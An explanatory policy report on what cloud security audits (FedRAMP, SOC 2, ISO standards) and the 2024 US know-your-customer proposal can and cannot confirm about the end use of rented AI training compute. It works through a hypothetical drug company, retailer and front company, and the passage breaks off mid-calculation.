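# Verifying the end use of AI training compute: what cloud security audits and customer checks can confirm

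## Four things one might verify about rented computing power

AI developers often train their models on computers that belong to somebody else. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers by running a large body of data through it, and a big model can need thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), for weeks. Few organisations own that many chips, but many more can afford to rent them from a cloud provider for a month and use them over the internet.

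Governments want to know who rents computing power and why. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs these restrictions, explains in its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that models trained on such chips can improve the design of advanced weapons and surveillance systems. Renting weakens the restrictions. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies in the mid-2020s could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on the same chips in other countries.

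Verifying the end use of training compute means establishing what purpose the rented computation, or the resulting model, serves. Two older practices are relevant. Security certification, such as the US government's FedRAMP programme for cloud services, assesses how well a provider protects its systems. Know-your-customer checks, which banks have carried out for decades, establish who a client is. Neither practice was developed to establish what a computer is computing, or for whom.

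### From the chip to the customer's customer

The standard definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) comes from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards agency. The customer obtains processing, storage and networks and can run "arbitrary software" on them, including its own operating system, so the customer decides what the machines are used for. A provider of web-based email, by contrast, supplies the application and therefore knows what the program does.

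Several companies may stand between the chip and the person who benefits from it. One firm owns the chips. A data-centre operator supplies the building, power and cooling. A cloud provider runs the software that allots machines to customers and bills them. A reseller may buy machine time in bulk and sell it on under its own contracts. The customer signs with the provider or the reseller, and may in turn train a model on commission for someone else or rent the machines out again. The company that owns the machines may therefore not know the end user, meaning whoever actually uses the computing power.

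The chain can also be very short. Google, for example, trains its own models in data centres it builds. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud providers could help to enforce AI rules, warns that a provider and a developer have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting when they are the same firm or close partners. In a long chain, by contrast, each company deals mainly with its immediate neighbours, so the chip owner may know the operator well but know nothing about the reseller's clients.

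### Who controls the machine, and who can see into it

Cloud companies share security work with their customers, and how they divide it largely determines who can observe what. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, makes the provider responsible for everything from the physical building up to the host operating system and the virtualisation layer, the software that splits one physical computer into several virtual ones. The customer is responsible for the operating system inside its own virtual machine, the applications, the data and the firewall settings. AWS calls these security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud, respectively. Heim and colleagues explain that customers who rent "bare metal", a whole physical machine without the provider's virtualisation layer, are responsible for all the software, though the provider still controls the network.

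Heim and colleagues reviewed providers' privacy policies and talked to large and small firms about the data they keep. Providers hold names, billing addresses, card details and the internet addresses from which users log in, much of which a customer can fake. They also hold billing records of how many chips of which type a customer used and for how many hours, which a customer can hardly alter. They measure power draw and the traffic between machines, and some also measure how hard each chip is working. A customer could distort those measurements by running its software in an odd way, but would probably lose performance. Providers do not normally collect or inspect code, data or training settings, and their terms of service generally rule this out except to keep the service running or when the law requires it.

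It is hard to verify what rented computing power is used for from the provider's records. The most reliable ones cover how much computing power a customer used. Records of who the customer is are only as reliable as the identity checks behind them, and the data that would come closest to revealing the purpose is in the part of the system that the customer controls.

### Four questions

The phrase "trusted cloud" tends to combine four questions worth separating: whether the facility is secure, who the customer is, what workload is running, and what the workload is for.

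Facility security covers locks, guards, software patches and the separation of one customer's data from another's. Heim and colleagues judge that current measures, if the customer does its part, probably suffice against opportunistic intruders but almost certainly not against state-backed hacking groups. Even a data centre that could keep out those groups would still rent to anyone who passed its sign-up procedure, and the measures that protect honest customers' data from thieves would also keep curious staff from seeing what a dishonest customer was doing.

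Suppose the provider has confirmed that the customer is an old drug company with well-known shareholders. The provider still doesn't know the workload, meaning the type and scale of computation the customer runs. With 1,000 GPUs, the company can train one large model or fifty small ones, answer queries with a model it finished last year, or simulate molecules without AI. It could also secretly sublet the machines to someone the provider doesn't know.

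Knowing the workload would be valuable, but it is hard to verify. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both classifying workloads and verifying what a chip has computed as unsolved problems. Even if measurements could prove that 1,000 GPUs spent a month training a language model, that model could become an assistant for hospital clerks, a tool for sorting intelligence reports, or both, because a developer can adapt a general model to new uses after the rental has ended. The end use may not be settled at the time of the training run.

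Heim and colleagues propose that providers collect declarations of intended use from customers who rent enough hardware to train the most advanced models, and compare them with what automated classification of the workload suggests. This comparison could catch a customer who declares film rendering and trains a language model, but not one who truthfully declares a language model and lies about who will receive it.

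### Three customers with the same order

In a hypothetical example, three customers of one provider each rent 1,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs for 30 days. A drug company trains a model that predicts how proteins behave. A retailer trains a recommender, the system that picks which products to show a shopper. A front company, set up to hide the party behind it, trains a language model for a military client.

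Two units describe the size of such an order. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind that training repeats in enormous numbers, and training compute is the total number of FLOP spent on a model. By the calculation in the technical reference page *peak FLOPS*, an H100 can perform about 989 trillion of them per second at 16-bit precision. For each customer the most that the month can hold is therefore:

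1,000 chips × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Real training runs fall well short of peak performance. Heim and colleagues assume 34 per cent utilisation in one of their own estimates, and at that rate each customer gets about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a hundred times as much.

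Export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. For the H100:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip, or 15.8 million for 1,000 chips

TPP is a rate, so it stays the same whether the customer keeps the chips for a day or a year, while the FLOP count grows with every hour of use. A US rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for computing power supplied to companies from China and certain other countries. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this is about 750 H100s, so all three orders exceed the threshold in size.

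In every quantity so far the three customers are identical. The differences lie elsewhere:

| Where one could look | Drug company | Retailer | Front company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 1,000 GPUs, 720 hours | 1,000 GPUs, 720 hours | 1,000 GPUs, 720 hours |
| Company registers and bank records | Long history, known owners | Long history, known owners | Short history, a stand-in as owner |
| Power, chip and network measurements | Long training run | Long training run, probably with a different pattern of memory traffic | Long training run |
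| Code and data | Protein sequences | Purchase and browsing records | Text, some of it from the client |
| Recipient of the model | Its own laboratory | Its own web shop | The military client |

A basic identity check would pass all three, since the front company is a properly registered firm with a real director and a working bank account. Finding the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the firm, takes more effort. For risky clients, banks use "enhanced due diligence", which, as Heim and colleagues note, can include commissioning intelligence reports on the people behind a company. Even a perfect ownership report might miss the military connection, because the front company could belong to a private businessman whose only tie to the military is a sales contract.

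Measurements from the machines might pick out the retailer, but they would be less useful for telling the other two apart. Developers build many protein models on the same basic design as language models, so the chips do much the same arithmetic. The code and data would easily distinguish all three if someone were allowed to inspect them. Evidence about the recipient is mostly outside the data centre, in a contract, a payment or a meeting. The provider meters the data that leaves its network, so it may see a file the size of a finished model go to the front company's office, but it would not learn where the file goes next.

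Which of these facts matters depends on the rule in force. The 2023 executive order had a special reporting requirement for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so for the drug company a verifier would have needed to establish what the dataset contained. For the retailer, the purpose may matter most. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat to national security. If the retailer is Chinese, how it uses the 1,000 GPUs therefore determines whether the chips' supplier needs a licence. For the front company, the client's identity is decisive. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule also covers customers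 who train models for companies in the restricted countries. If the client were a Chinese arms manufacturer, for example, the rule would apply whatever the front company's own nationality.

### What an audit consists of

Most of the formal assurance that cloud providers offer comes from audits, and every audit has the same five parts. It starts with a claim, such as that only authorised staff can enter the data halls. Criteria make the claim testable, for instance by requiring a badge and a code at every door and the removal of people's access within a day of their leaving the company. The evidence might be door logs, a sample of 25 former employees' accounts and a walk through the building. An assessor, preferably independent of the provider, weighs the evidence against the criteria. The assessor then signs a finding that the provider met those criteria over a period, such as one calendar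 year, or sometimes on a single date. This finding is narrower than a statement that the provider is trustworthy.

Cloud security audits cover the provider's side of the shared-responsibility model. AWS's *Security in Amazon EC2*, the documentation for the company's main computer-rental service, says that third-party auditors regularly test the security "of" the cloud, the half that AWS runs. An auditor doing that job during the month in question would reach the same finding whether the tenant was the drug company, the retailer or the front company, because none of the audit criteria concern what tenants compute.

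Audit criteria could also cover the tenants. A standard might require the provider to identify the beneficial owner of every customer renting more than 500 GPUs. The auditor would then check a sample of customer files for a completed form, an extract from the company register and a named owner. The front company's file could contain all three. Unless the criteria also required someone to check those documents against outside sources, the auditor would correctly report that the provider had followed its procedure, and the stand-in owner would remain on record as the real one.

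To check criteria about workloads, an auditor would need measurements that the provider can take and the customer cannot easily distort. To check criteria about purpose in the front company's case, the auditor would need a copy of the company's agreement with its military client, which an auditor hired by the cloud provider has no right to demand.

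## FedRAMP: what a US government cloud certification examines

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, certifies the security of cloud services for US federal agencies. The programme dates from 2011 and for a long time spread its requirements across guidance documents and FAQs, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In June 2026, FedRAMP published a single rulebook, the Consolidated Rules for 2026.

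The rulebook also renamed "FedRAMP authorization" to "FedRAMP Certification." According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the name changed because many people inside and outside government had read the old one as a blanket acceptance of risk on behalf of every agency. Each agency still decides for itself whether to use a certified service.

Suppose the provider in the earlier example, which rents 1,000 GPUs each to a drug company, a retailer and a front company, also wants to sell GPU time to a federal health agency. It applies for certification, and the assessor arrives while the three customers are training their models.

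### Drawing the boundary

The provider first determines which parts of its business FedRAMP will assess. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires it to identify everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. This can include staff and procedures as well as machines and software. The provider must also explain how information flows through these parts and describe any outside services whose failure could harm the data. It may submit material about the rest of its business, but must mark that material as uncertified.

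FedRAMP (2026) defines federal customer data narrowly, as whatever an agency or its authorised users upload, store or otherwise supply to the service. The definition excludes anything that belongs to commercial customers, as well as account information, telemetry (the measurements a provider collects from its machines) and other metadata that the provider generates. Of the four organisations renting GPUs in the example, only the health agency owns data that the scheme exists to protect.

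Whether the cluster that the other three use falls inside the boundary depends on how the provider has built its service. If the agency's jobs run on the same pool of machines, the pool is in scope. If the provider keeps a separate government cluster with its own network and staff, the commercial cluster is probably out of scope. Some shared systems would stay in scope, such as the one that gives administrators their access rights, because a fault there could expose the agency's data. A company that trains models in its own data centre and sells no cloud service to agencies has no reason to apply.

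Outsiders can check part of this on the FedRAMP Marketplace, the programme's public catalogue. According to FedRAMP's change log, product pages there have described each certified service within an offering since November 2026. A reader can find out whether a provider's GPU rental service is certified, but the entry does not identify the chips behind any particular rental. A provider's FedRAMP status is weak evidence even about the security of a given commercial AI cluster until somebody has checked what the certification boundary covers.

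### From application to decision

The provider next chooses a type of certification and a class. The older type, Rev5, takes its name from the fifth revision of a federal catalogue of security controls and relies mainly on documented plans. The newer type, 20x, relies mainly on measured outcomes. The four classes represent increasing levels of assurance:

- Class A is a stepping stone for providers that plan to go higher. The certification rules of FedRAMP (2026) let them enter with another recent audit, such as a SOC 2 Type II report.
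- Class B replaces the old "Low" level.
- Class C replaces "Moderate".
- Class D replaces "High", the level that a US export programme for foreign data centres borrowed in 2024.

A provider that picks 20x Class C must show that it meets a set of key security indicators, which FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* describes as measurable evidence that protections work in practice. FedRAMP's *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026) includes some typical ones: the provider keeps a central, tamper-resistant log of events, reviews its logs persistently, and keeps testing its machines' configurations. A Class C provider must have at least two automated checks for every indicator and supply six months of past results. Class D requires at least four checks per indicator and eighteen months of results. A new applicant without that much history needs the means to collect it.

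An independent assessor, which the provider hires from a list of firms that FedRAMP recognises, then tests the provider's claims. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) divides the work into verification, which establishes that a measure exists as documented, and validation, which establishes that it has the intended effect. For a firewall, the provider first supplies evidence that the blocking rules are in place, and then evidence that they block traffic, such as figures on blocked and admitted connections. Assessors must examine the measures at a technical level, including the underlying code where appropriate, and may not rely only on documents and screenshots. The provider may use representative samples if it explains them.

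The assessor's findings go into the provider's Security Decision Record, which explains how the provider meets each requirement. The provider submits this record with an overview of the service and a real or sample progress report. The provider must have checked the whole package in the seven days before submission, and the independent assessment must be no more than three months old unless an assessor has since reviewed the changes.

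FedRAMP then decides whether to certify the provider. Assessors used to recommend for or against a provider, but when FedRAMP runs the assessment, they "no longer make overall recommendations for Certification", according to *What's Changing in 2026*, FedRAMP's guidance for assessors. They explain their methods, findings and concerns, and FedRAMP draws the conclusion. On the older path, where a federal agency sponsors the provider, the agency in most cases still relies on the assessor for a complete recommendation. The change takes the final judgement away from a firm that the provider pays, but it does less to make the evidence independent, since most of it still comes from the provider.

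The same guidance bars assessors from enforcing "ghost rules", requirements that do not appear on FedRAMP's website. This protects providers from arbitrary demands, but it also means that an assessor who felt uneasy about the front company could not require an investigation of that company's clients as a condition of passing.

Few providers have been through the new process. FedRAMP announced the first full 20x Class C certification on 2 November 2026, and in October it was still consulting on the requirements for a Class D pilot.

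### Staying certified

A certificate describes a service at one point in time, but cloud services change every day, so providers have follow-up duties. FedRAMP used to call these duties continuous monitoring and now calls them ongoing certification, because for many providers the old term had come to mean little more than scanning for known software flaws.

Vulnerability detection is the most frequent of these duties. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires providers to search persistently for weaknesses through scans, simulated attacks, bug bounties and other methods. A Class C provider should test a sample of similar machines every three days, and anything likely to drift from its assessed configuration every fourteen days. If it finds a flaw in the most severe category that attackers could probably exploit from the internet, it should at least reduce the risk within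 two days. A Class D provider should do so within twelve hours.

Providers must also report important changes. Davis Wright Tremaine describes three categories of change. Routine recurring changes need no notice. An "adaptive" change raises no substantial new risk, and the provider notifies FedRAMP and its agency customers within 10 business days of finishing it. A "transformative" change could alter an agency's view of the risk, so the provider gives notice 30 business days before starting, sends final plans 10 business days before starting, and reports again after completion and after testing. Signing up a new tenant is an ordinary sale, so even a tenant renting 1,000 GPUs would trigger no notice unless its arrival affected the system's security or privacy.

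Every three months, the provider sends a report to FedRAMP and its agency customers. According to FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026), the report's contents include past and planned changes, vulnerabilities the provider has accepted, and security incidents. The report must also name every agency that uses the service directly, but it doesn't have to name other customers. Class C and D providers must also hold a live quarterly review where agencies can ask questions.

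The independent assessor returns at least once a year for Classes B to D. Under 20x, the annual assessment covers every key security indicator. Under Rev5, it covers a fixed list of controls, and the rest must be assessed within three years.

The definition of a reportable incident shows how little these duties do to police use. FedRAMP counts a violation of an acceptable use policy, the part of a provider's terms that sets out what customers may not do, as an "incident". But providers have to report an incident to FedRAMP only if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Suppose the provider discovers the front company's military client and finds a breach of its terms. The health agency's data is untouched, so the next quarterly report can correctly state that no reportable incident occurred.

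The rules take effect in stages. FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines* gives most of the dates below. The date for the vulnerability rules follows a directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, as FedRAMP (2026) explains in a public notice.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2026 | New 20x applications must follow the rules |
| 7 December 2026 | Vulnerability rules bind providers of both types, with a grace period to 7 March 2027 |
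| 1 January 2027 | New Rev5 applications and existing 20x certifications must follow the rules; existing Rev5 services begin a phased transition |
| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications |
| 1 February 2028 | The last grace periods end, and services that do not comply lose certification |
| 31 December 2028 | The 2026 rules expire by this date; existing Rev5 certifications stay active until at least then |

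### The three customers under assessment

In the most favorable case for FedRAMP, the drug company, the retailer and the front company share a pool of machines with the health agency, so all their GPUs are in scope. The assessor could then expect to see the following evidence.

| Evidence | What it might reveal about the three customers |
|---|---|
| Inventory of machines and information flows | How the provider keeps tenants apart |
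| Tests of firewalls and isolation | Whether one tenant can reach another's data |
| Sample of account records | Names and access rights of some customers' administrators |
| Logs and the provider's reviews of them | Login times, login locations and administrative actions |
| Vulnerability and repair records | Almost nothing, since they concern the provider's own systems |
| Incident records | Misconduct that the provider had already noticed |

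The account records might bring the assessor close to asking who the customer is. The Rev5 list for Class C includes identity proofing, with evidence of identity and confirmation of an address, but these controls apply to people who need accounts. The front company's director is a real person and would pass, so the owner and the military client would stay hidden.

The scope and evidence rules don't require the provider to collect a customer's contracts with its own clients or a description of its training data, so the provider can pass while serving all three tenants.

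### Who defines "unauthorised"

Some of the controls sound as if they do concern use. Rev5 draws on SP 800-53, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, and FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* reproduces the texts. Three of them are relevant here:

- SI-4, on system monitoring, requires the organisation to identify "unauthorized use of the system".
- AC-2(12) requires it to monitor accounts for "atypical usage". This applies to Classes C and D.
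- AU-6, on log review, requires it to look for "inappropriate or unusual activity".

Each of these controls leaves blanks for the organisation to fill in. SI-4 leaves open the techniques for finding unauthorised use, AC-2(12) leaves open the meaning of atypical usage, and AU-6 leaves open what kind of activity to look for and how often. FedRAMP used to fill in many such blanks for everyone, but in 2026 it removed most of its values and let providers set their own, hoping they would compete on quality. The provider therefore largely decides what counts as suspicious, and the assessor checks whether the provider follows that definition.

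NIST's guidance, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-2(12): Account Monitoring for Atypical Usage*, gives as examples of atypical usage access at times of day or from locations that do not fit a person's normal pattern. Such monitoring can expose a stolen password or a rogue employee. The front company's activity would look normal, because its engineers would log in from their own office during their usual hours and its GPUs would run at full load for a month, as expected of a customer that had rented 1,000 GPUs for that long.

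The parent control, AC-2, comes even closer in its wording, because it requires the organisation to authorise access based on "intended system usage", among other things. The phrase more naturally refers to the job an account is for, such as administering a database or reading reports, though a provider could take it as a reason to ask every large tenant what it plans to do. On either reading, the control does not require anyone to check the answer against outside evidence.

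A willing provider could still use these controls by defining atypical usage to include a tenant whose chip and network measurements do not match its declared workload. The assessor would then have to confirm that this check existed and worked. But another provider could define atypical usage as "logins from two countries within an hour" and also pass. An outsider cannot tell from the certificate alone which definition the assessor tested.

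Assessors do not have to test all of these controls every year. Under Rev5, they must test AU-6 annually, and AC-2(12) annually for Classes C and D. They need to test the basic SI-4 control, the one that mentions unauthorised use, only once every three years, although they must test several of its extensions annually in the higher classes. Under 20x, log review is a separate indicator, which FedRAMP links to both AU-6 and SI-4. It requires persistent review and audit of logs but does not specify what reviewers should look for.

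### Other certificates

The other best-known cloud certificates share this limitation. SOC 2, which the American accountancy profession developed, is an accountant's report on a provider's controls. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the provider can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report describes the controls on one date, while a Type II report covers how well they worked over a period. Processing integrity means that the system processes data completely, accurately and as authorised, so an accountant could be satisfied that the front company's jobs ran exactly as it ordered them, whatever their purpose.

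ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An accredited certification body checks that the organisation has identified its security risks, chosen controls to deal with them, and kept both under review. The organisation sets the scope of the system under review, as it does in FedRAMP, but ISO/IEC 27001 does not tie that scope to federal customer data. A certificate may cover an entire company or a single service.

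Germany's C5 catalogue, from the federal cybersecurity office BSI, is designed for cloud services and leads to an auditor's attestation. It goes further than the others by also covering the provider's legal jurisdiction, the location of data and the handling of government requests for access, which helps a customer judge who might obtain its data. The auditor examines the provider on the customer's behalf and would learn little about what the customer does.

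ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to examining what AI is used for. Published in 2023, it sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, and its controls address the intended use of AI systems and their effects on people. A cloud provider's certificate covers the AI activities that the provider has placed in scope, such as a chatbot it sells, and would normally exclude a customer's private training run. The drug company could obtain its own certificate for its protein model, and an auditor would look at documents about the model's intended use. The front company could also obtain one by plausibly claiming that its model was for customer service. Its auditor would be assessing a management system and would have no mandate to look for a hidden client.

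### Is it fair to expect more?

One could reasonably object that Congress and the agencies wanted FedRAMP to protect government data in commercial clouds, not to establish why a retailer trains a recommendation model. Confidentiality is one of its central aims. If a provider opened its tenants' files to look for forbidden purposes, it would create the kind of access that the audit is supposed to restrict, and a thief or a dishonest employee could exploit it.

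The objection succeeds as a defence of FedRAMP, but a FedRAMP certificate is still not evidence about end use, because the scheme deliberately does not examine what customers use the cloud for. Confidentiality is a strong reason not to read a customer's code and data, but a much weaker reason not to check who owns the company or ask it to declare what it is training. Banks ask their clients such questions and still keep their accounts confidential.

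Good security can also help someone who later investigates how the compute was used. Tamper-resistant logs make it harder for a provider or an intruder to alter the records of a rental, and strong account controls tie actions to particular people. Prosecutors who obtained a warrant for the front company's records two years later would benefit from these protections, but only if the provider still had the records. The Rev5 control on keeping audit records lets the organisation define how long it keeps them.

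### Microsoft's government cloud

Two investigations by ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, give reason for caution about how well such audits establish what they are meant to.

ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (2025) described how Microsoft maintained cloud systems for the US military. Engineers abroad, including in China, worked out what needed doing but were not allowed to touch the systems. Instead, "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances, carried out the engineers' instructions. The escorts were supposed to stop anything harmful, but many had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. One escort told ProPublica that the escorts had to trust the engineers because they could not tell whether the work was malicious.

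Microsoft replied that its staff and contractors worked in line with US government requirements, that the foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that it had told the government about the escorts. Within days it stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud. ProPublica did not show that anyone had abused the arrangement. Its reporting showed that the control could satisfy a checklist, because a cleared American typed every command, yet give much less protection than the description suggested. An assessor could easily verify that an escort was present, but validating the measure would have required giving an escort a harmful command to see whether the escort noticed.

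In 2026 ProPublica examined FedRAMP's approval of Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of Microsoft services for agencies and contractors that handle sensitive information. It reported that FedRAMP's reviewers had spent years asking for a full explanation of how the service protected data moving between machines. In late 2024 they wrote that they lacked confidence in its overall security because the documentation was poor. FedRAMP still approved the service, which many agencies already relied on. Microsoft said it had provided thorough documentation and met the programme's requirements. FedRAMP's general position is that certification gives each agency information for its own decision about risk, but does not accept the risk on the agency's behalf.

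That position is consistent, but it gives the agencies a difficult task. If FedRAMP's specialists could not get a clear picture of GCC High, a small agency with a handful of security staff was unlikely to do better. Wide use of the service also made refusal difficult, because agencies would have had to move their work elsewhere.

Both cases began under the older rules, and the 2026 rules address some of the weaknesses. Assessors must now test whether measures work, and FedRAMP can publicly revoke a provider's certification for missing a deadline. But the provider still describes its own system, and a large provider knows far more about that system than any assessor can learn in a few weeks. In an audit of end use, the assessor would also rely on the provider for facts that the provider had to get from a customer, who might have good reason to lie.

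## The 2024 US proposal to make cloud providers identify their customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers investigate their own customers, which FedRAMP assessors have no mandate to do. Every American company that rents out servers would have had to verify who its foreign customers were and who owned them, and to report any foreign customer that trained a sufficiently powerful AI model. The department has not adopted the rule, and the AI part lost its legal basis a year after the proposal. The draft still shows in detail what banks' know-your-customer (KYC) duties would look like for cloud providers.

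### From hackers' servers to AI training

The proposal began as a response to foreign hackers. Chinese and Russian groups rented servers from American cloud companies to get a domestic internet address and avoid notice, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*, and the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor American networks. If investigators traced an attack to one of these servers, the hackers could drop it and rent another. Providers normally asked customers only for an email address and a means of payment, so their records might not reveal who the hackers were.

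President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. According to the law firm Steptoe's *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers IaaS New Know Your Customer Requirements*, the order directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to identify their foreign customers and keep records on them. It also provided for "special measures", which are restrictions on foreign countries or persons that use American clouds for attacks. That September the department published an advance notice, which asks for ideas before a formal proposal, and received 21 comments.

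AI became part of the discussion two years later, when Egan and Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that the US government make sure companies renting out computing power know who is using it to build the most capable models. The scheme would apply above a compute threshold, which the government would adjust over time to cover only high-risk development. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would need enough technical staff to design and enforce the scheme with industry, and would have to persuade other countries to adopt matching rules.

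An identity rule aimed at hackers has to cover almost every account, because a hacker needs only one cheap server. Developers of frontier models need thousands of GPUs, so a rule aimed at them could examine a few customers closely and leave the rest alone.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make IaaS providers report foreign customers who train large models with potential for malicious cyber activity, and to make foreign resellers verify their own customers. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) presented the order as a further step under the same national emergency over cyberattacks that Executive Order 13984 had relied on. The department proposed rules to carry out both orders in a single document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National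 Emergency* (2024). Its identity checks would therefore cover nearly every kind of server rental, while its AI reporting duty would cover only the very largest training jobs.

### Whom the provider would have to identify

The core of the draft is the customer identification program, a written procedure for establishing who a customer is. The full text is in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a public archive of AI laws and policies. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to collect:

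- the customer's name and address, and the places from which it will use the service
- for a company, the country under whose law it exists and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and a telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer logs in, with the date and time of each login, which the provider would go on recording

The provider would then have to check this information against documents, other sources such as databases, or both, until it could "form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". It could choose its own methods in proportion to the risk. The department left out national identification numbers because it considered verifying them unduly burdensome.

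The draft defines a beneficial owner as an individual who holds at least 25 per cent of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public how to define substantial control. Providers would have to verify foreign beneficial owners in the same way as foreign customers, require customers to tell them about new beneficial owners, and recheck the information periodically.

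These duties apply to every service on which customers can run their own software, including free trials. The department also reads them as covering content delivery networks and proxy services. An account is exempt if the customer and all its beneficial owners are American and the provider has used reasonable diligence to confirm this. The duties also do not apply to foreign subsidiaries of American providers, because the rule does not count them as American providers.

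If the three customers who each rent 1,000 GPUs for 30 days used an American provider, the provider would only have to confirm that the drug company is American and has American owners. It would have to verify the Chinese retailer and whoever controls it. The front company is a Delaware firm whose registered owner, the stand-in, is an American citizen. Unless the provider discovered that he was a stand-in, the account that should worry the government most would be exempt. If he were a foreigner, the provider would have to verify him, and he would pass. The military client would probably not count as a beneficial owner, because it has only a contract.

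### Resellers, certifications and an exemption

The draft treats American resellers as providers with all the same duties, though they may adopt the identification program of the company whose services they resell. The department cannot directly regulate foreign resellers, so the American provider would have to require them to run their own program as a condition of doing business. A provider that finds a reseller neglecting this would have to act, and would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knows the reseller has not fixed the problem. In a chain with one reseller, the provider would therefore learn how the reseller checks its clients, but not necessarily who those clients are.

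Each year the provider would certify its program and those of its foreign resellers to the department, attesting that its program meets the rule. The certification would list the number of customers, the foreign resellers, the tools for detecting malicious activity and large training runs, and the number of foreign customers' accounts the provider had failed to verify, with a date for closing each one. The department could read the written program, assess providers it considered risky, and request an audit. The proposal differed most from a security certification in not requiring audits of every provider, though the department asked for comments on whether to require internal or third-party ones.

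The Commerce Secretary could exempt a provider from the identification duties if it set up an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". The provider would list red flags, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, look for them, and respond by contacting the customer, monitoring the account or closing it. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider cooperates with law enforcement and shares threat information with other providers.

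This exemption makes sense for hacking, because a company that notices attacks from its servers within minutes may do more good than one that keeps copies of customers' passports. It works poorly for overseeing AI training, because a training run attacks nobody while it runs and would probably raise none of the red flags. The exempt provider would no longer have to identify the front company's owner and would be no more likely to notice the client. Its only remaining duty would be to report large training runs, from which the draft allows no exemption.

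The draft's special measures would let the Secretary forbid providers to serve a particular foreign person or customers in a particular country, or set conditions on that service. The grounds for these measures are a pattern of malicious cyber activity through American clouds, and do not include training a model for a foreign military.

| Duty or power | Time limit in the draft |
|---|---|
| Start of compliance | Expected within one year of the final rule |
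| Handing the written program to the department | 10 days after a request |
| Certification | Every year |
| Report on a foreign customer's large training run | 15 days after the transaction, or after the provider learns of it |
| A foreign reseller's training report | 15 days to reach the provider, 30 days from the transaction to reach the department |
| Answer to the department's follow-up questions | 15 days |
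| Special measure | No duty on providers for the first 180 days; lapses after 365 days unless extended |
| Keeping identity records | Two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it |

Several of these periods are long compared with a training run. A customer whose runs each take 30 days could finish six in a row before a special measure required any provider to turn it away. If the customer came through a foreign reseller, the department might not receive the training report until the day the run ended.

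Civil penalties go up to $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, each order in the example is worth $1.44 million, so the maximum civil penalty would be $2.88 million. Wilful violations could bring criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### The report on large training runs

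One section of the draft covers what customers compute. It would require providers to report any transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that might lead to the training of a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity".

That definition has two parts. First, the model must meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other technical features of concern. A dual-use foundation model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and is useful in many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Second, the model must have capabilities that could aid or automate cyberattacks or related activities,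 such as finding software flaws or producing disinformation.

Nobody can measure the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, so a provider could hardly apply this test when it signs a contract. The draft therefore leaves it to the department to publish technical conditions, which may include an amount of training compute, and to update them. Until it did so, Executive Order 14110 supplied a stopgap: more than 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster in one data centre capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. The three customers are far below that. At the 34 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s would need

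10²⁶ ÷ (1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.34) ≈ 3 × 10⁸ seconds, or more than nine years,

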